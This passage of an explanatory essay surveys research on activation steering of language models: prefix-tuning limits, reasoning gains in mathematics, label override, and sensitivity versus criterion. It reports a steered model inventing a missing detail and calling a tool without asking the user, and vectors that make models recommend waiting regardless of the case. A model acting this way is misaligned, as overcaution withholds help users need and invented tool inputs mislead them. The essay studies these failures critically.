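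Adila and colleagues trained their vectors on the benchmark tasks, at every layer. Their success shows that useful fixed vectors exist for such tasks, but it gives no reason to expect that we can derive one from descriptions of a wise person.

### What prompts and prefixes can add

Researchers have studied a similar question about prompts for longer than about steering. Prefix-tuning places learned vectors before the user's text at every layer and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) showed in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that, within a layer, this is very similar to steering.

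The reason lies in attention, the operation by which each token gathers information from other tokens. Each token divides its attention into shares that add up to 1. A prefix takes some share a for itself and reduces all the others in proportion. If a token gave 60% of its attention to one word and 30% to another, and the prefix takes half, the two words get 30% and 15%. The first still gets twice as much as the second. With t for the original result and s for the constant vector that the prefix contributes, the new result is

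as + (1 − a)t

The direction of the push, s, is the same for every input. Only its strength varies.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences with very small transformers. They trained one to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time, and then tried to make it sort in descending order. Fine-tuning all the weights reached 85% accuracy, but prefix-tuning reached 0% because the model had learned to look for the smallest digits first and a prefix could not reverse that.

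Another model had learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two. Its input didn't show which task the user wanted, so it did each about a quarter of the time. With a suitable prefix, it did any chosen task 90% to 98% of the time. This is a clear case of elicitation, because the model already had all four skills and the prefix only selected one.

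In a deeper model with the same four skills, a prefix produced a task the model had never seen, sorting upwards and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. A fixed vector can therefore combine skills as well as select them, so what a model "already has" includes more than its training tasks. But a prefix reached only 1% accuracy on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, a task that a two-layer transformer can solve exactly.

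A push in one layer does affect attention in the next. Leaving aside normalisation and word order, the attention score that token i gives to token j is hᵢᵀHhⱼ, where H is a table of weights. If steering has added αv to both tokens, the score becomes

hᵢᵀHhⱼ + αhᵢᵀHv + αvᵀHhⱼ + α²vᵀHv

For a given token i, the second and fourth terms are the same for every j, so they cancel when the layer converts scores into shares. The only change left is αvᵀHhⱼ, which raises or lowers the attention that token j receives, regardless of which token i is attending to it. Steering might make every part of an answer attend more to words about risk. But in that layer it can't create a new link between two particular tokens, such as the cost of the van's repairs and the price the van would fetch afterwards. Fine-tuning can create such a link because it changes H.

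Theorems that seem to conflict with this describe what transformers can do with suitable weights. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function if given the right prompt. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) reports that a prefix on one attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. A transformer built to read its prompt as a program can run any program, much as a computer can, but nobody trains chat models to read a steering vector as a program.

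In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) constructed a transformer and proved that, with the right prompt, it can approximate any reasonably smooth function. They also proved that a given one-layer transformer cannot reproduce certain simple sets of examples with a prompt of any length. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied prompts made of ordinary text and proved that a very short prompt will rarely enable a model to do a long task that it otherwise fails. A prompt much longer than the task tends to make the model give the same answer to every question of the same length.

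A model may also be unable to combine things it knows separately. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained small networks to predict tosses of coins with every possible bias. Learned prefixes could adapt the networks almost perfectly to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. The prefixes failed when the coin was equally likely to be a 20% coin or an 80% coin, but changing the networks' weights worked. A prefix works like earlier evidence, which narrows the network's expectations to one range of biases. This task requires the network to keep two extremes open and rule out everything between them.

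Genewein and colleagues also found that learned prefixes could make even untrained networks predict well, which fits the theorem about random weights. Given either result, we can't say that constant inputs never create a skill.

### Reaching the same answer by another route

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether steering, when it produces the right answer, puts the model in the same state as a good prompt would. They used two language tasks. Qwen had to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama had to translate English words into Spanish.

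Researchers gave each model ten examples with the answers shuffled, so that "dog" might appear with the Spanish word for "cat". A steering vector built from correctly matched examples pushed the models back toward the right answers. The vector does not seem to work by recreating the state that correct examples produce, because copying that state directly into the same layer had less than 2% of the effect of copying it into that layer and all later ones.

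The steering vectors were also 77 times as large as the natural difference between the two states in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama, and they produced 54% and 82% of the full effect, respectively. At the natural size, they did almost nothing. Shih and colleagues chose these two settings because steering worked well in them, so the sizes may not be typical. Still, even a vector that makes a model choose better may do so by pushing it toward certain answers, without starting the deliberation that a good prompt would.

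### Writing as extra computation

The argument so far covers a single pass through the layers, which produces one token. But each pass can use the text that earlier passes produced. If steering changes an early word, it also changes the activations that the model uses to compute every later word. A fixed vector can therefore cause changes that depend on the question.

A third hypothetical betting model can multiply two numbers or compare a number with $10 in one pass, but it cannot do one after the other. When it has to answer at once, it compares the prize with $10, takes all four bets and gets 2 of 4 right. If a vector makes it write the average winnings first, it writes $18, $4, $20 and $4, compares each number with $10 on the next pass, and gets all four right. The vector contains no information about any bet. It only makes the model write down the intermediate step.

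Real models have the same limit. Their layers can perform only so many operations in sequence before each token, but writing out steps lets them continue a longer calculation.

Another experiment by Shih and colleagues shows that a model can use its own writing this way. They trained models to follow a series of moves in which the order matters, and to write down the current state after each one. In one version, the moves were equivalent to turning and flipping a square. The researchers then altered the model's internal record of a state it had just written, but left the visible token unchanged. In 91% of cases the model applied the next move to the altered state, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind, so it was evidently working from the written state. But training had rewarded these models for doing this, and an ordinary chat model may rely less on what it writes.

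Feedback also carries mistakes forward. Williams and colleagues' networks predicted a chaotic system accurately as long as they received its true values, but drifted away from those values once they had to continue from their own predictions. Written steps help only if the model usually gets each one right.

This may account for some of the experiments in which steering raises accuracy. It is also the most plausible way for a "wise" vector to improve decisions, because people associate wisdom with thinking before answering. But the added text has to contain something the model can use when it generates later tokens. For example, if the model has written "If you finish the van, you will have £2,000 left", it can compare that figure with today's offer of £3,500, which it couldn't do with a general remark such as "There is rarely a single right answer".

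### The claim that survives

The claim that a fixed vector cannot supply a missing ability cannot be tested if we count an ability as present whenever some vector brings it out. We need evidence of the ability that doesn't depend on the vector. A model might show the ability when prompted, as Bas and Novak's model did when asked to answer as Marie Curie, or it might get the answer right in a few of many attempts. If a fixed vector produced a skill that careful prompting and repeated sampling had never revealed, that would count against the claim.

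A fixed vector applies the same shift to every input, so it can improve a model's decisions only if the weights already contain the parts of a better computation and that shift can bring them into use. The model may run this computation in a single pass or over many written steps, but it must be able to carry out each step itself.

We don't know how much good judgement today's models have but don't use. They may have a good deal, and larger models presumably have more. But drawing on it requires finding the right shift, and comparing "wise" with "unwise" texts is a poor way to look for it. In the second betting model, a vector would help only if it pushed the unit that multiplies chance by prize, and by the right amount. Texts that praise prudence could easily yield a vector that makes the model more reluctant to bet without activating that unit.

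## When does steering improve reasoning?

Researchers have found shifts that improve a model's answers, without using "wise" and "unwise" texts to find them. In several experiments from 2026, steering helped models solve many more problems, and in some it more than doubled their accuracy. Almost all the problems came from mathematics or formal logic.

### Steps a base model can already take

A base model has learned only to predict text. A thinking model is a base model trained further to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. This training takes two main forms. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to success. In distillation, the model learns to imitate the reasoning of a stronger model, called its teacher.

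In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild nine thinking models by applying a few steering vectors to their base models. They first sorted the sentences in each thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a vector that made the base model more likely to write what the thinking model would have written at that point.

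If the base model and the thinking model would generate the same next token, the hybrid of the two models outputs it. If their tokens differ, a classifier uses the thinking model's activations to identify which kind of step should come next. The base model then generates the token while steered with the vector for that step, and a small network sets the vector's coefficient.

The table gives the results for two thinking models that share a base model, Qwen2.5-32B. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and MATH500 is harder.

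| Training of the thinking model | Test | Base model | Hybrid | Thinking model | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Distillation | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| Distillation | MATH500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

On three mathematics tests, the hybrids for the four models trained by reinforcement learning recovered about 76% of the gap on average, while steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues report recovery of about 11%. That figure appears to include a model trained with both methods, because the four purely distilled models average 8.5%.

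This contrast is good evidence of elicitation. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so it mostly strengthens steps the base model already takes sometimes, whereas distillation can add steps it cannot take. If vectors only bring out steps the base model can already take, they should work for reinforcement learning and mostly fail for distillation, as they did. Larger base models also recovered more of the gap to their distilled versions, presumably because they could already take more of the teacher's steps. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that better training of the vectors might narrow the difference.

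However, the stronger thinking model decides when to steer the hybrid and toward which step, and it might pass on answers through these choices. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors on a few tokens carry too little information for that, but fifty choices among 15 vectors could carry about 195 bits (50 × log₂ 15), and a three-digit answer needs only about 10 bits. The distilled models give a better reason to doubt that answers leaked, because their hybrids steered 12% to 24% of tokens, with guides that were about as accurate, and still recovered little.

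The hybrid's gains depended heavily on choosing the right kind of step and steering at the right time. In two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. When the researchers picked the kind of step at random, it recovered 20% to 28%. When they steered at random points, the larger model recovered 28% and the smaller one did slightly worse than with no steering. In Johnson and colleagues' terms, the vectors supply something like object-level strategies, while deciding which strategy fits the situation is metacognition. The hybrid's metacognition, which is closer to wisdom, comes from a model that acquired it through training.

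An earlier experiment shows that a direction can be present in a base model without having a useful effect there. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, where a model abandons one approach and tries another, often after writing "wait". They fed a thinking model's reasoning to its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and computed a vector from the base model's activations shortly before each change of approach. Adding this vector to the thinking model made it write words like "wait" much more often. Adding the same vector to the base model had no such effect, nor did adding one computed from the thinking model's activations.

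So the direction existed before the training, but the base model had no mechanism for turning it into backtracking. This thinking model was distilled, and Venhoff and colleagues tested the same pair of models. Their hybrid scored 44.0% on GSM8K, below the base model's 45.6%.

Ward and colleagues counted words and did not measure accuracy. Even random noise made the thinking model write "wait" somewhat more often. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports how often steering made models backtrack, test examples and express uncertainty. A model may voice more doubt without doubting the right steps, so a vector for expressing uncertainty is not necessarily one for humility, although the two sound similar.

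### Switching on a habit of reasoning

Some models have a thinking mode that the user can turn on or off. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, used three of these to build a vector by the ordinary recipe. They averaged a model's activations with thinking on, subtracted the average with thinking off, and added the difference at every token while thinking was off. They tested the models on 120 problems from mathematics competitions, with 16 attempts at each. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

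| Setting | Correct | Reflective words per 1,000 tokens | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 17.8% | 3.1 | 4,268 |
| Coefficient 0.5 | 23.1% | 5.6 | 4,940 |
| Coefficient 1 | 33.5% | 10.3 | 6,850 |
| Coefficient 1.5 | 43.5% | 15.3 | 10,773 |
| Coefficient 2 | 45.1% | 17.8 | 14,587 |
| Thinking on | 55.7% | 18.3 | 17,782 |

The reflective words include "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "might", and plainer ones such as "since" and "hence". Accuracy, the use of reflective words and length rose together. In each of the three models, the best steering coefficient recovered roughly 70% of the gap between thinking off and thinking on.

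Liu and Honavar studied such models after other researchers had trained them with thinking off. This training often raises accuracy, but it also moved the models' activations toward the thinking mode. When Liu and Honavar subtracted that movement from nine successfully trained versions, 42% to 79% of the gain in accuracy disappeared. Much of the gain apparently came from restoring thinking behavior that the user had switched off, rather than from the model becoming better at answering directly.

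Steering also seems unable to raise accuracy above what the model reaches with thinking on. Adding the vector to the best trained version of Qwen3-8B raised its accuracy from 47.2% to 55.3%, close to the original model's 55.7% with thinking on. A larger coefficient lowered accuracy again. The latent capability here is the reasoning the model does in thinking mode, which the user could have turned on with a setting.

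A much narrower intervention can have a similar effect. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, steered a small distilled model with one feature from a sparse autoencoder. The feature is active on words like "Oh!" that express surprise or realisation in conversation. They tested the model on Countdown, a task that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy on 1,024 problems from 27.1% to 54.8%, and reversing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

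Strengthening the feature made the model question itself, check its results, backtrack, set subgoals and work backwards from the target more often. Kim and colleagues estimate that these strategies accounted for about a fifth of the effect on accuracy. They attribute the rest, a direct effect in their statistical model, to a better search for solutions, but did not trace it in the same detail. Other conversational features, chosen at random, raised accuracy about 4 percentage points more than random features unrelated to conversation, so the surprise feature was unusually effective even among conversational features.

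Kim and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that the model reasons by simulating a conversation between different viewpoints. A simpler explanation is that "Oh!" or "wait" prompts the model to try again. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) cautions that a feature which seems to represent reasoning may only respond to certain words. But if a model has learned to try again after such words, steering with that feature might be enough to improve its reasoning.

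### Letting correct answers shape the vector

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer, starting from zeros, to produce more correct answers. They left the model's weights unchanged and used no trait description or contrasting texts. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 14.3% to 42.9%, compared with 43.8% for full fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B went from 11.7% to 25.8%, compared with 26.4% for full fine-tuning.

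The starting scores are low partly because each token was sampled with some randomness. When the models always picked the most probable next token, Qwen scored 24.8% and Llama 21.5% without steering. These improvements are over a third as large as Qwen's gain from steering and about 70% as large as Llama's.

Sinii and colleagues also trained vectors at single layers to see how they worked. In Qwen, the last-layer vector mostly made the model begin its answer with "To", as in "To find the area, …". Adding that word to the prompt without steering gave about three quarters of the vector's accuracy gain. In Llama, the last-layer vector made "Step" more likely. A single word can apparently improve accuracy if it begins a worked solution.

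Vectors in the middle layers of the network did better and were harder to explain. At two of these layers in Qwen, Sinii and colleagues trained a second vector at right angles to the first, and neither of the new vectors was as accurate as the original. Venkatesh and Kurapath, by contrast, found that vectors with quite different directions produced similar trait scores. Two layers in one model are limited evidence, but accuracy may depend more on a vector's direction than a judge's ratings do.

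Examples of correct reasoning can also shape a vector. Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, mostly used logic problems with two proofs, one in ordinary English and one in symbols. They looked for 32 directions along which a model's activations on the two proofs varied together. Because the proofs share their logic but not their wording, this comparison should remove much of the register. While the model reasoned, they amplified the part of each activation along these directions. The shift therefore depends on the activation, unlike the shift from a fixed vector.

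Steering raised accuracy in all 20 combinations of five models and four tests, by 1.6 to 11 percentage points. Putting three worked examples in the prompt did better than steering in 11 of the 20, so an ordinary prompt could probably produce much of the same improvement.

A steering vector can still pick up style when the data behind it contains correct answers. *RealControlBench* (2026) describes a mathematics vector made by contrasting correct solutions from GPT-5.1 with the steered model's own attempts. GPT-5.1's solutions are right more often, but they are also written in GPT-5.1's style.

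### When reflective words do some work

In the thinking-mode experiment, the vector that added "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" also more than doubled accuracy. A judge could easily take these words for humility, but the gain in accuracy counts against the view that steering toward wisdom would only change the tone.

The words that steering adds can improve reasoning when later text depends on them. Suppose a model playing Countdown writes 30 + 25 − 3 × 4 = 43. If it then writes "Wait, that's too big", it tries again. The reflective reply about the half-restored van includes "I hold this lightly", but nothing later in the reply depends on that phrase.

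Liu and Honavar's results at other layers help to separate the words from the work. All used a coefficient of 1:

| Where they added the vector | Correct | Reflective words per 1,000 tokens | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 17.8% | 3.1 | 4,268 |
| Layer 12 | 25.4% | 4.3 | 6,527 |
| Layer 20 | 33.5% | 10.3 | 6,850 |
| Layer 24 | 22.4% | 6.7 | 4,260 |
| Layer 28 | 20.8% | 6.3 | 4,473 |

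At layers 24 and 28, steering doubled the number of reflective words, but the answers were hardly longer and accuracy rose by only 3 to 5 points. At layer 12, the number of reflective words rose much less, but the answers became about 50% longer and accuracy rose by almost 8 points. These results cover only a few settings in one model, but they suggest that additional reasoning matters more than reflective words.

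Another of Liu and Honavar's tests is closer to steering with a "wise" vector. In thinking mode, a model first explores the problem and then writes out a clean solution. They built a second vector from the clean solutions alone, again subtracting the average with thinking off. Steering Qwen3-8B with it halved the length of the answers, and accuracy was 15.9%, slightly lower than without steering. The model wrote in the style of a finished solution without the exploration that normally comes before one. Texts that a model writes as a wise adviser are also mostly finished advice, so a vector made from them might have the same problem.

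The clean-solution vector also helps to rule out the possibility that the thinking vector raised accuracy only by stopping the model from repeating itself. With thinking off, one of the other models, MiniCPM4.1-8B, got stuck repeating itself in 32% of attempts, and the thinking vector nearly eliminated this. The clean-solution vector reduced the repetition to 4%, but accuracy fell from 18.0% to 14.8%.

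Better reasoning can come with fewer reflective words. When Fang and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on one set of logic problems, "think", "know", "assume" and similar verbs became 17% less common, while connectives such as "so" and "since" became 5% more common. Chains of reasoning that had led to wrong answers without steering were about ten steps shorter with it. In one example, the unsteered model had already reached the fact it needed but kept repeating that it could not conclude anything, while the steered model drew the conclusion and stopped.

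A more candid account of the reasoning does not necessarily improve the answer either. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes vectors that make models more likely to acknowledge cues in their written reasoning. Accuracy changed little, rising in some cases and falling in others, and slightly more of the reasoning was garbled or repetitive.

### What a "wise" vector would lack

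Every experiment that raised accuracy involved correct answers or valid proofs in some way. Sinii and colleagues trained their vectors on correct answers. Fang and colleagues used proofs or formal logic to find their directions, and tuned the method on held-out problems. Venhoff and colleagues used thinking models to decide when to steer, and their method worked best when reinforcement learning had rewarded those models for correct answers. The vectors for surprise and for the thinking mode did not require correct answers, but the models they steered had already learned to reason at length. Kim and colleagues' model had learned from DeepSeek-R1, whose training rewarded accurate answers.

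A vector built from a description of wisdom is not tied to right answers in this way. It might still activate good judgement that a model has but does not use, much as the thinking vector activated reasoning. But Liu and Honavar could compare two modes with a measured difference in performance, since one solved 56% of the problems and the other 18%. Nobody knows whether a model playing a wise adviser decides any better than the same model playing a rash one.

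Wisdom also differs from backtracking in that it describes how well a model chose what to do, rather than a particular step it can take. Calling a second mechanic about the van is wise if the first estimate looks doubtful, but foolish if the buyer will be gone by the evening. A set of wise texts will therefore contain many different operations, which may mostly cancel out when averaged.

Steering does not always need precise timing. Liu and Honavar added the same vector at every token, and it worked, probably because their models had already learned when to check a result and when to carry on. The base models in the hybrid experiment had not, so they needed a guide. Even in thinking models, constant steering can be too indiscriminate. *VERS* (2026) reports that its direction for checking does not distinguish necessary checks from unnecessary ones, and that this lowers accuracy on hard problems.

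Steering toward one useful operation might therefore improve decisions more than steering toward wisdom in general. For the woman with the van, that operation could be writing down what each option would leave her with before recommending one.

### From mathematics to judgement

Mathematics suits this kind of steering unusually well. If the target is 32 and the model reaches 43, it can check that the answer is wrong, and another attempt takes only a few more tokens. So a vector that makes the model try again will often help, even if it carries no information about which attempt is right.

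Part of the woman's decision can be checked in this way. If the model has confused the money already spent with the money still to spend, a second look may reveal the mistake. But she also has to decide whether to trust the mechanic's estimate of £6,000, and rereading won't show whether it is too high. A model that keeps writing about it might notice a consideration it had missed, or it might just add reasons for the view it started with. Johnson and colleagues associate wisdom with problems that calculation cannot settle, and on these a model usually can't spot an error the way it can see that 43 is not 32.

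There is a little evidence about how far the gains carry over. Fang and colleagues took the directions they had found on artificial logic puzzles and applied them unchanged to LogiQA, a set of logical reading problems, where accuracy rose by 2.6 to 4.4 points. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense by asking what is likely to happen next in an everyday situation, accuracy went from 65.2% to 65.0%. The directions therefore didn't help on the task that is probably closer to practical judgement.

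Venhoff and colleagues say their method is hard to test outside mathematics because their categories of reasoning step lean toward it, and some are specific to numerical calculation. The vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained did not always work on other models, even closely related ones. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is specialised in mathematics, lowered the mathematics scores of the general chat version. Vectors from the general base model improved the chat version's scores by about half as much as its own vectors did.

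Some habits that people associate with good judgement might still help a model reason. Before recommending anything, it could estimate how often similar plans succeed, or make the best case for the option it is about to reject. Whether this helps depends on how well the model can use the result. Writing out the neglected case could change a wrong decision if the model can recognise which case is stronger. Otherwise, it will give a more balanced answer but make the same choice.

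Steering may also help less in a model that already thinks before it answers. Steering brought Qwen3-8B up to the level of its thinking mode, but no further. A "wise" vector that worked only by making a model think longer would probably add little if thinking was already on. To add more, it would have to direct that thinking toward something the model tends to overlook.

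## How can one tell a real repair from a shift in answers?

Mathematics problems have so many possible answers that a steering vector can't raise accuracy just by favouring one of them. But practical decisions often come down to two or three options, such as selling a van or keeping it. If a model chooses one option too rarely, a vector that pushes every decision toward that option can raise the model's score, even if the model gets no better at telling when that option is right.

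### A perfect score from a single word

Yuan and Vlachos (2026) found a clear case of this in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. They gave models pairs of statements and asked whether the second followed from the first ("entailment") or conflicted with it ("contradiction"). For example, "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", while "Alice is married to Alice" conflicts with "Alice is married to Bob".

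Llama 3.2 1B, a very small chat model, answered "entailment" almost every time, so it got more than 99% of the entailments right and all 4,957 contradictions wrong. Yuan and Vlachos built a steering vector to correct this and applied it only to the contradictions. The model then got every contradiction right, and its other answers stayed the same because they weren't steered.

But steering only on contradictions requires already knowing the answers, so Yuan and Vlachos also steered the model on 500 entailments. Its correct answers fell from 498 (99.6%) to 202 (40.4%), and it labelled the other 298 as contradictions.

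Some of the original contradictions are debatable. According to the answer key, if Alice is next to Bob and Bob is next to Charlie, then Alice can't be next to Charlie. But three people at a small round table are all next to one another. This makes the model's initial failure look less serious, but it doesn't make the 298 new errors any less wrong.

### Why the vector captured the label

To build the vector, Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the model's average activation on wrong answers from its average on right ones. According to their appendix, both sets consisted of contradictions. The model had got 100 of them right with the help of examples in the prompt, and 100 wrong without examples. Since there were only two possible answers, every right answer was the word "contradiction" and every wrong one was the word "entailment":

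v = mean(h before "contradiction") − mean(h before "entailment")

The vector might also have contained some difference in reasoning, but the data gave no way to separate that from the difference in wording. In the earlier worked example, labelling texts by outcome removed most of the register, but that fails here because all the questions have the same right answer.

(In one place the main text describes the sets differently, with entailments as the successes and contradictions as the failures. The model would then have written "entailment" in both sets, which can't explain a push toward "contradiction", so the appendix is probably right.)

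The researchers added the vector at layer 13 of 16, close to the output. A model chooses its next word by multiplying its final activation by a table U, which gives every word a score. If we ignore the last few layers, steering changes the scores to

U(h + αv) = Uh + αUv

The added term αUv is the same for every question. If v points from "entailment" toward "contradiction", steering does little more than add a constant to the score of one word.

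### Cross-rule transfer

Yuan and Vlachos turned their check into a general test called cross-rule transfer, which has four steps:

1. Without steering, find types of question that the model already answers correctly at least 95% of the time. They must have the same possible answers as the questions it gets wrong.
2. Steer the model on all of these questions.
3. Measure how much accuracy falls, and count how many of the new errors consist of the answer that the vector was meant to make more common.
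4. If accuracy stays at 95% or above, classify the result as a repair of the model's reasoning. If it falls and most errors consist of that one answer, classify it as a label override.

The shared answers are essential. Researchers often look for side effects on unrelated tasks such as trivia, but a push toward the answer "contradiction" wouldn't show up there, because no trivia question has it as a possible answer.

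A failed test is more informative than a passed one. A vector that did nothing would keep accuracy above 95%, so researchers also need to show a gain on the questions the model used to get wrong. The model may also prefer its answers by a wide margin on the questions it handles best, so a modest bias could change closer answers without changing those.

Several other experiments support the diagnosis. The model wrote out some reasoning before giving its label. Steering only at the label reproduced the full effect, while steering only during the reasoning corrected none of the contradictions. This is strong evidence that the vector did not work by improving the reasoning.

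Yuan and Vlachos also added a constant directly to the label's score, without any steering vector. They had tuned the constant to match the vector's effect, so some agreement was expected, but the two methods had exactly the same accuracy on three other sets of questions. On CLUTRR, a set about family relationships, accuracy was 50% both before and after steering, so someone who checked only accuracy would conclude that the vector had no effect. In fact, the model had switched from answering "entailment" every time to answering "contradiction" every time.

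Their other controls are harder to interpret. They fitted a mathematical conversion between Llama's activations and those of Qwen 3.5 9B, then transferred Llama's vector to Qwen, where it raised accuracy from 6.2% to 96.6%. The two models may represent the label in similar ways, but a shared representation of contradiction itself might have had the same effect. A vector built after shuffling the "right" and "wrong" labels also made the model answer "contradiction" every time. However, shuffling should cancel most of the difference between the sets, and whatever remained could as easily have pointed toward "entailment".

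The effect of weaker steering is also unclear. The collapse to 40.4% occurred at a coefficient of 1.5, and Yuan and Vlachos write that no smaller coefficient corrected the contradictions without ruining the entailments. They report 100% accuracy for coefficients from 0.25 to 1, both on their own questions and on CLUTRR, but the appendix says that these figures cover contradictions only. The unsteered scores beside them, 69.6% and 50%, are for a mixture of entailments and contradictions, which makes weaker steering seem to have solved both.

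If weaker steering did solve both, the model already distinguished the two and only needed a small shift toward "contradiction". The second betting model was like this, making perfect decisions with a shift of 20 but taking every bet once the shift passed 26.

### The result for Qwen

Qwen's own vector had a different effect: it pushed answers toward "entailment", which was the right answer to every question in the set. Steering raised Qwen's accuracy on these entailments from 45.2% to 74.2% and cut false contradictions from 270 to 129. Qwen's accuracy without steering was too low to qualify it for cross-rule transfer, so Yuan and Vlachos include it only for comparison.

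A researcher who saw only that set might report a large improvement in reasoning. On sets where the right answers were mixed, accuracy rose from 44% to 56% on CLUTRR and from 40% to 60% on a set about spatial relationships, but fell from 78% to 22% on ProntoQA, a set of logical deductions. After steering, Qwen answered "entailment" most of the time on all three.

Yuan and Vlachos also report that steering Qwen only on contradictions brought its accuracy to 100%. A push toward "entailment" can't explain that result, and they don't resolve the conflict. The evidence for label capture is therefore much stronger for Llama than for Qwen.

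### Fifty reasons to wait and fifty to act

A vector that favours "wait", "seek advice" or "compromise" could make a model seem wise for the same reason. If every test case involves someone about to do something rash, a model that always recommends waiting will do well. A test of cross-rule transfer would also include decisions that the model already gets right by recommending the opposite. For example, someone who smells gas should leave the building immediately, a driver whose oil light comes on should stop without first asking for advice, and a tenant whose landlord demands rent she has already paid shouldn't offer to pay half.

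Suppose a test has 50 cases in which waiting is right and 50 in which acting now is right. The numbers below are invented.

| | Recommends waiting when waiting is right | Recommends waiting when acting is right | Correct out of 100 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 65 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Cautious vector | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 60 | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| Discerning vector | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80 | 1.68 | 0.00 |

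If the test had included only the 50 cases where waiting is the right choice, the cautious vector would have raised accuracy from 60% to 90%, and the discerning vector only to 80%. Anyone choosing by accuracy on that test would have picked the vector that makes the model's decisions worse overall.

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. Let H be the share of cases in which the model recommends waiting when it should, and F the share in which it recommends waiting when it shouldn't. Then

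d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of case. The criterion, c, measures how much it takes to make the model recommend waiting, and is negative if the model does so readily. The cautious vector lowers c by about 1 and leaves d′ almost unchanged. The discerning vector more than doubles d′.

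Even when the cases are balanced, a simple shift in answers can raise accuracy if the model starts out favouring one answer. Suppose a reckless model recommends waiting in 15 of the 50 cases where it should and in 3 of the 50 where it shouldn't, so it gets 62 of the 100 right. If a cautious vector raises those numbers to 35 and 15, the model gets 70 right. But d′ rises only from 1.03 to 1.05, so the model has barely become better at telling the cases apart.

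That improvement is still worth having. A person who acts too readily can benefit from more caution, and most people would count that as part of growing wiser. But the same vector would harm a model that was already too careful, as with steering toward fear in the lottery example.

Cases are most useful in pairs that differ in one decisive fact. Suppose the mechanic admits that he is guessing what the finished van would sell for. If the buyer will hold the £3,500 offer for a week, the woman should probably get another estimate before deciding, but if the offer ends tonight, she should take it. A vector that makes the model recommend waiting in both versions hasn't improved its judgement.

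### Sensitivity and criterion in real models

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a test from pairs like these. Each question describes a situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is "a wise choice". A humidifier is a wise choice in a very dry room and an unwise one in a dangerously wet room. These choices require far less than most of what people mean by wisdom, but the right answers follow from a fixed rule, and the model has to take the situation into account to get both versions right.

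Researchers steered five models on When2Call, which tests how well a model decides whether to call a piece of software. They steered each model along a direction derived from its own "yes" and "no" answers, without using the answer key. All five made more calls, but accuracy changed by less than 4 percentage points and fell in three of them.

Two requests to Qwen3-8B show why. One user gave a name and a ticket number and asked for the status of a flight. The steered model correctly called the software, while the unsteered model did not. Another user asked for a temperature reading without saying which period it should cover. The steered model made up a period and called the software, when it should have asked the user. Over the whole test, steering added 9 correct calls and 21 mistaken ones.

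Across five benchmarks, steering the five models toward acting raised accuracy in only 2 of the 25 model-benchmark combinations and lowered it in 12. When Dong and colleagues used fifty labelled examples to choose the steering direction and strength for each combination, accuracy rose in 5 and fell in 1. But adding a constant to the score of an answer word, tuned in the same way, did just as well, raising accuracy in 5 of the 20 combinations where they could use it and lowering it in none.

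Sensitivity (d′) stayed fairly stable under steering partly because the researchers considered only coefficients that kept it within 25% of its original value. Better evidence comes from training models to imitate their own steered versions. Qwen3-8B gave the higher "yes" score to the right member of a pair 69% of the time before this training and 68% to 69% afterwards. Of the 189 pairs in which it had answered "no" both times, it now answered 50 correctly and said "yes" to both questions in 98. Training on the correct answers had a much larger effect, raising accuracy on new questions of the same kind by 17 to 24 percentage points, but the gain in sensitivity did not carry over to other benchmarks.

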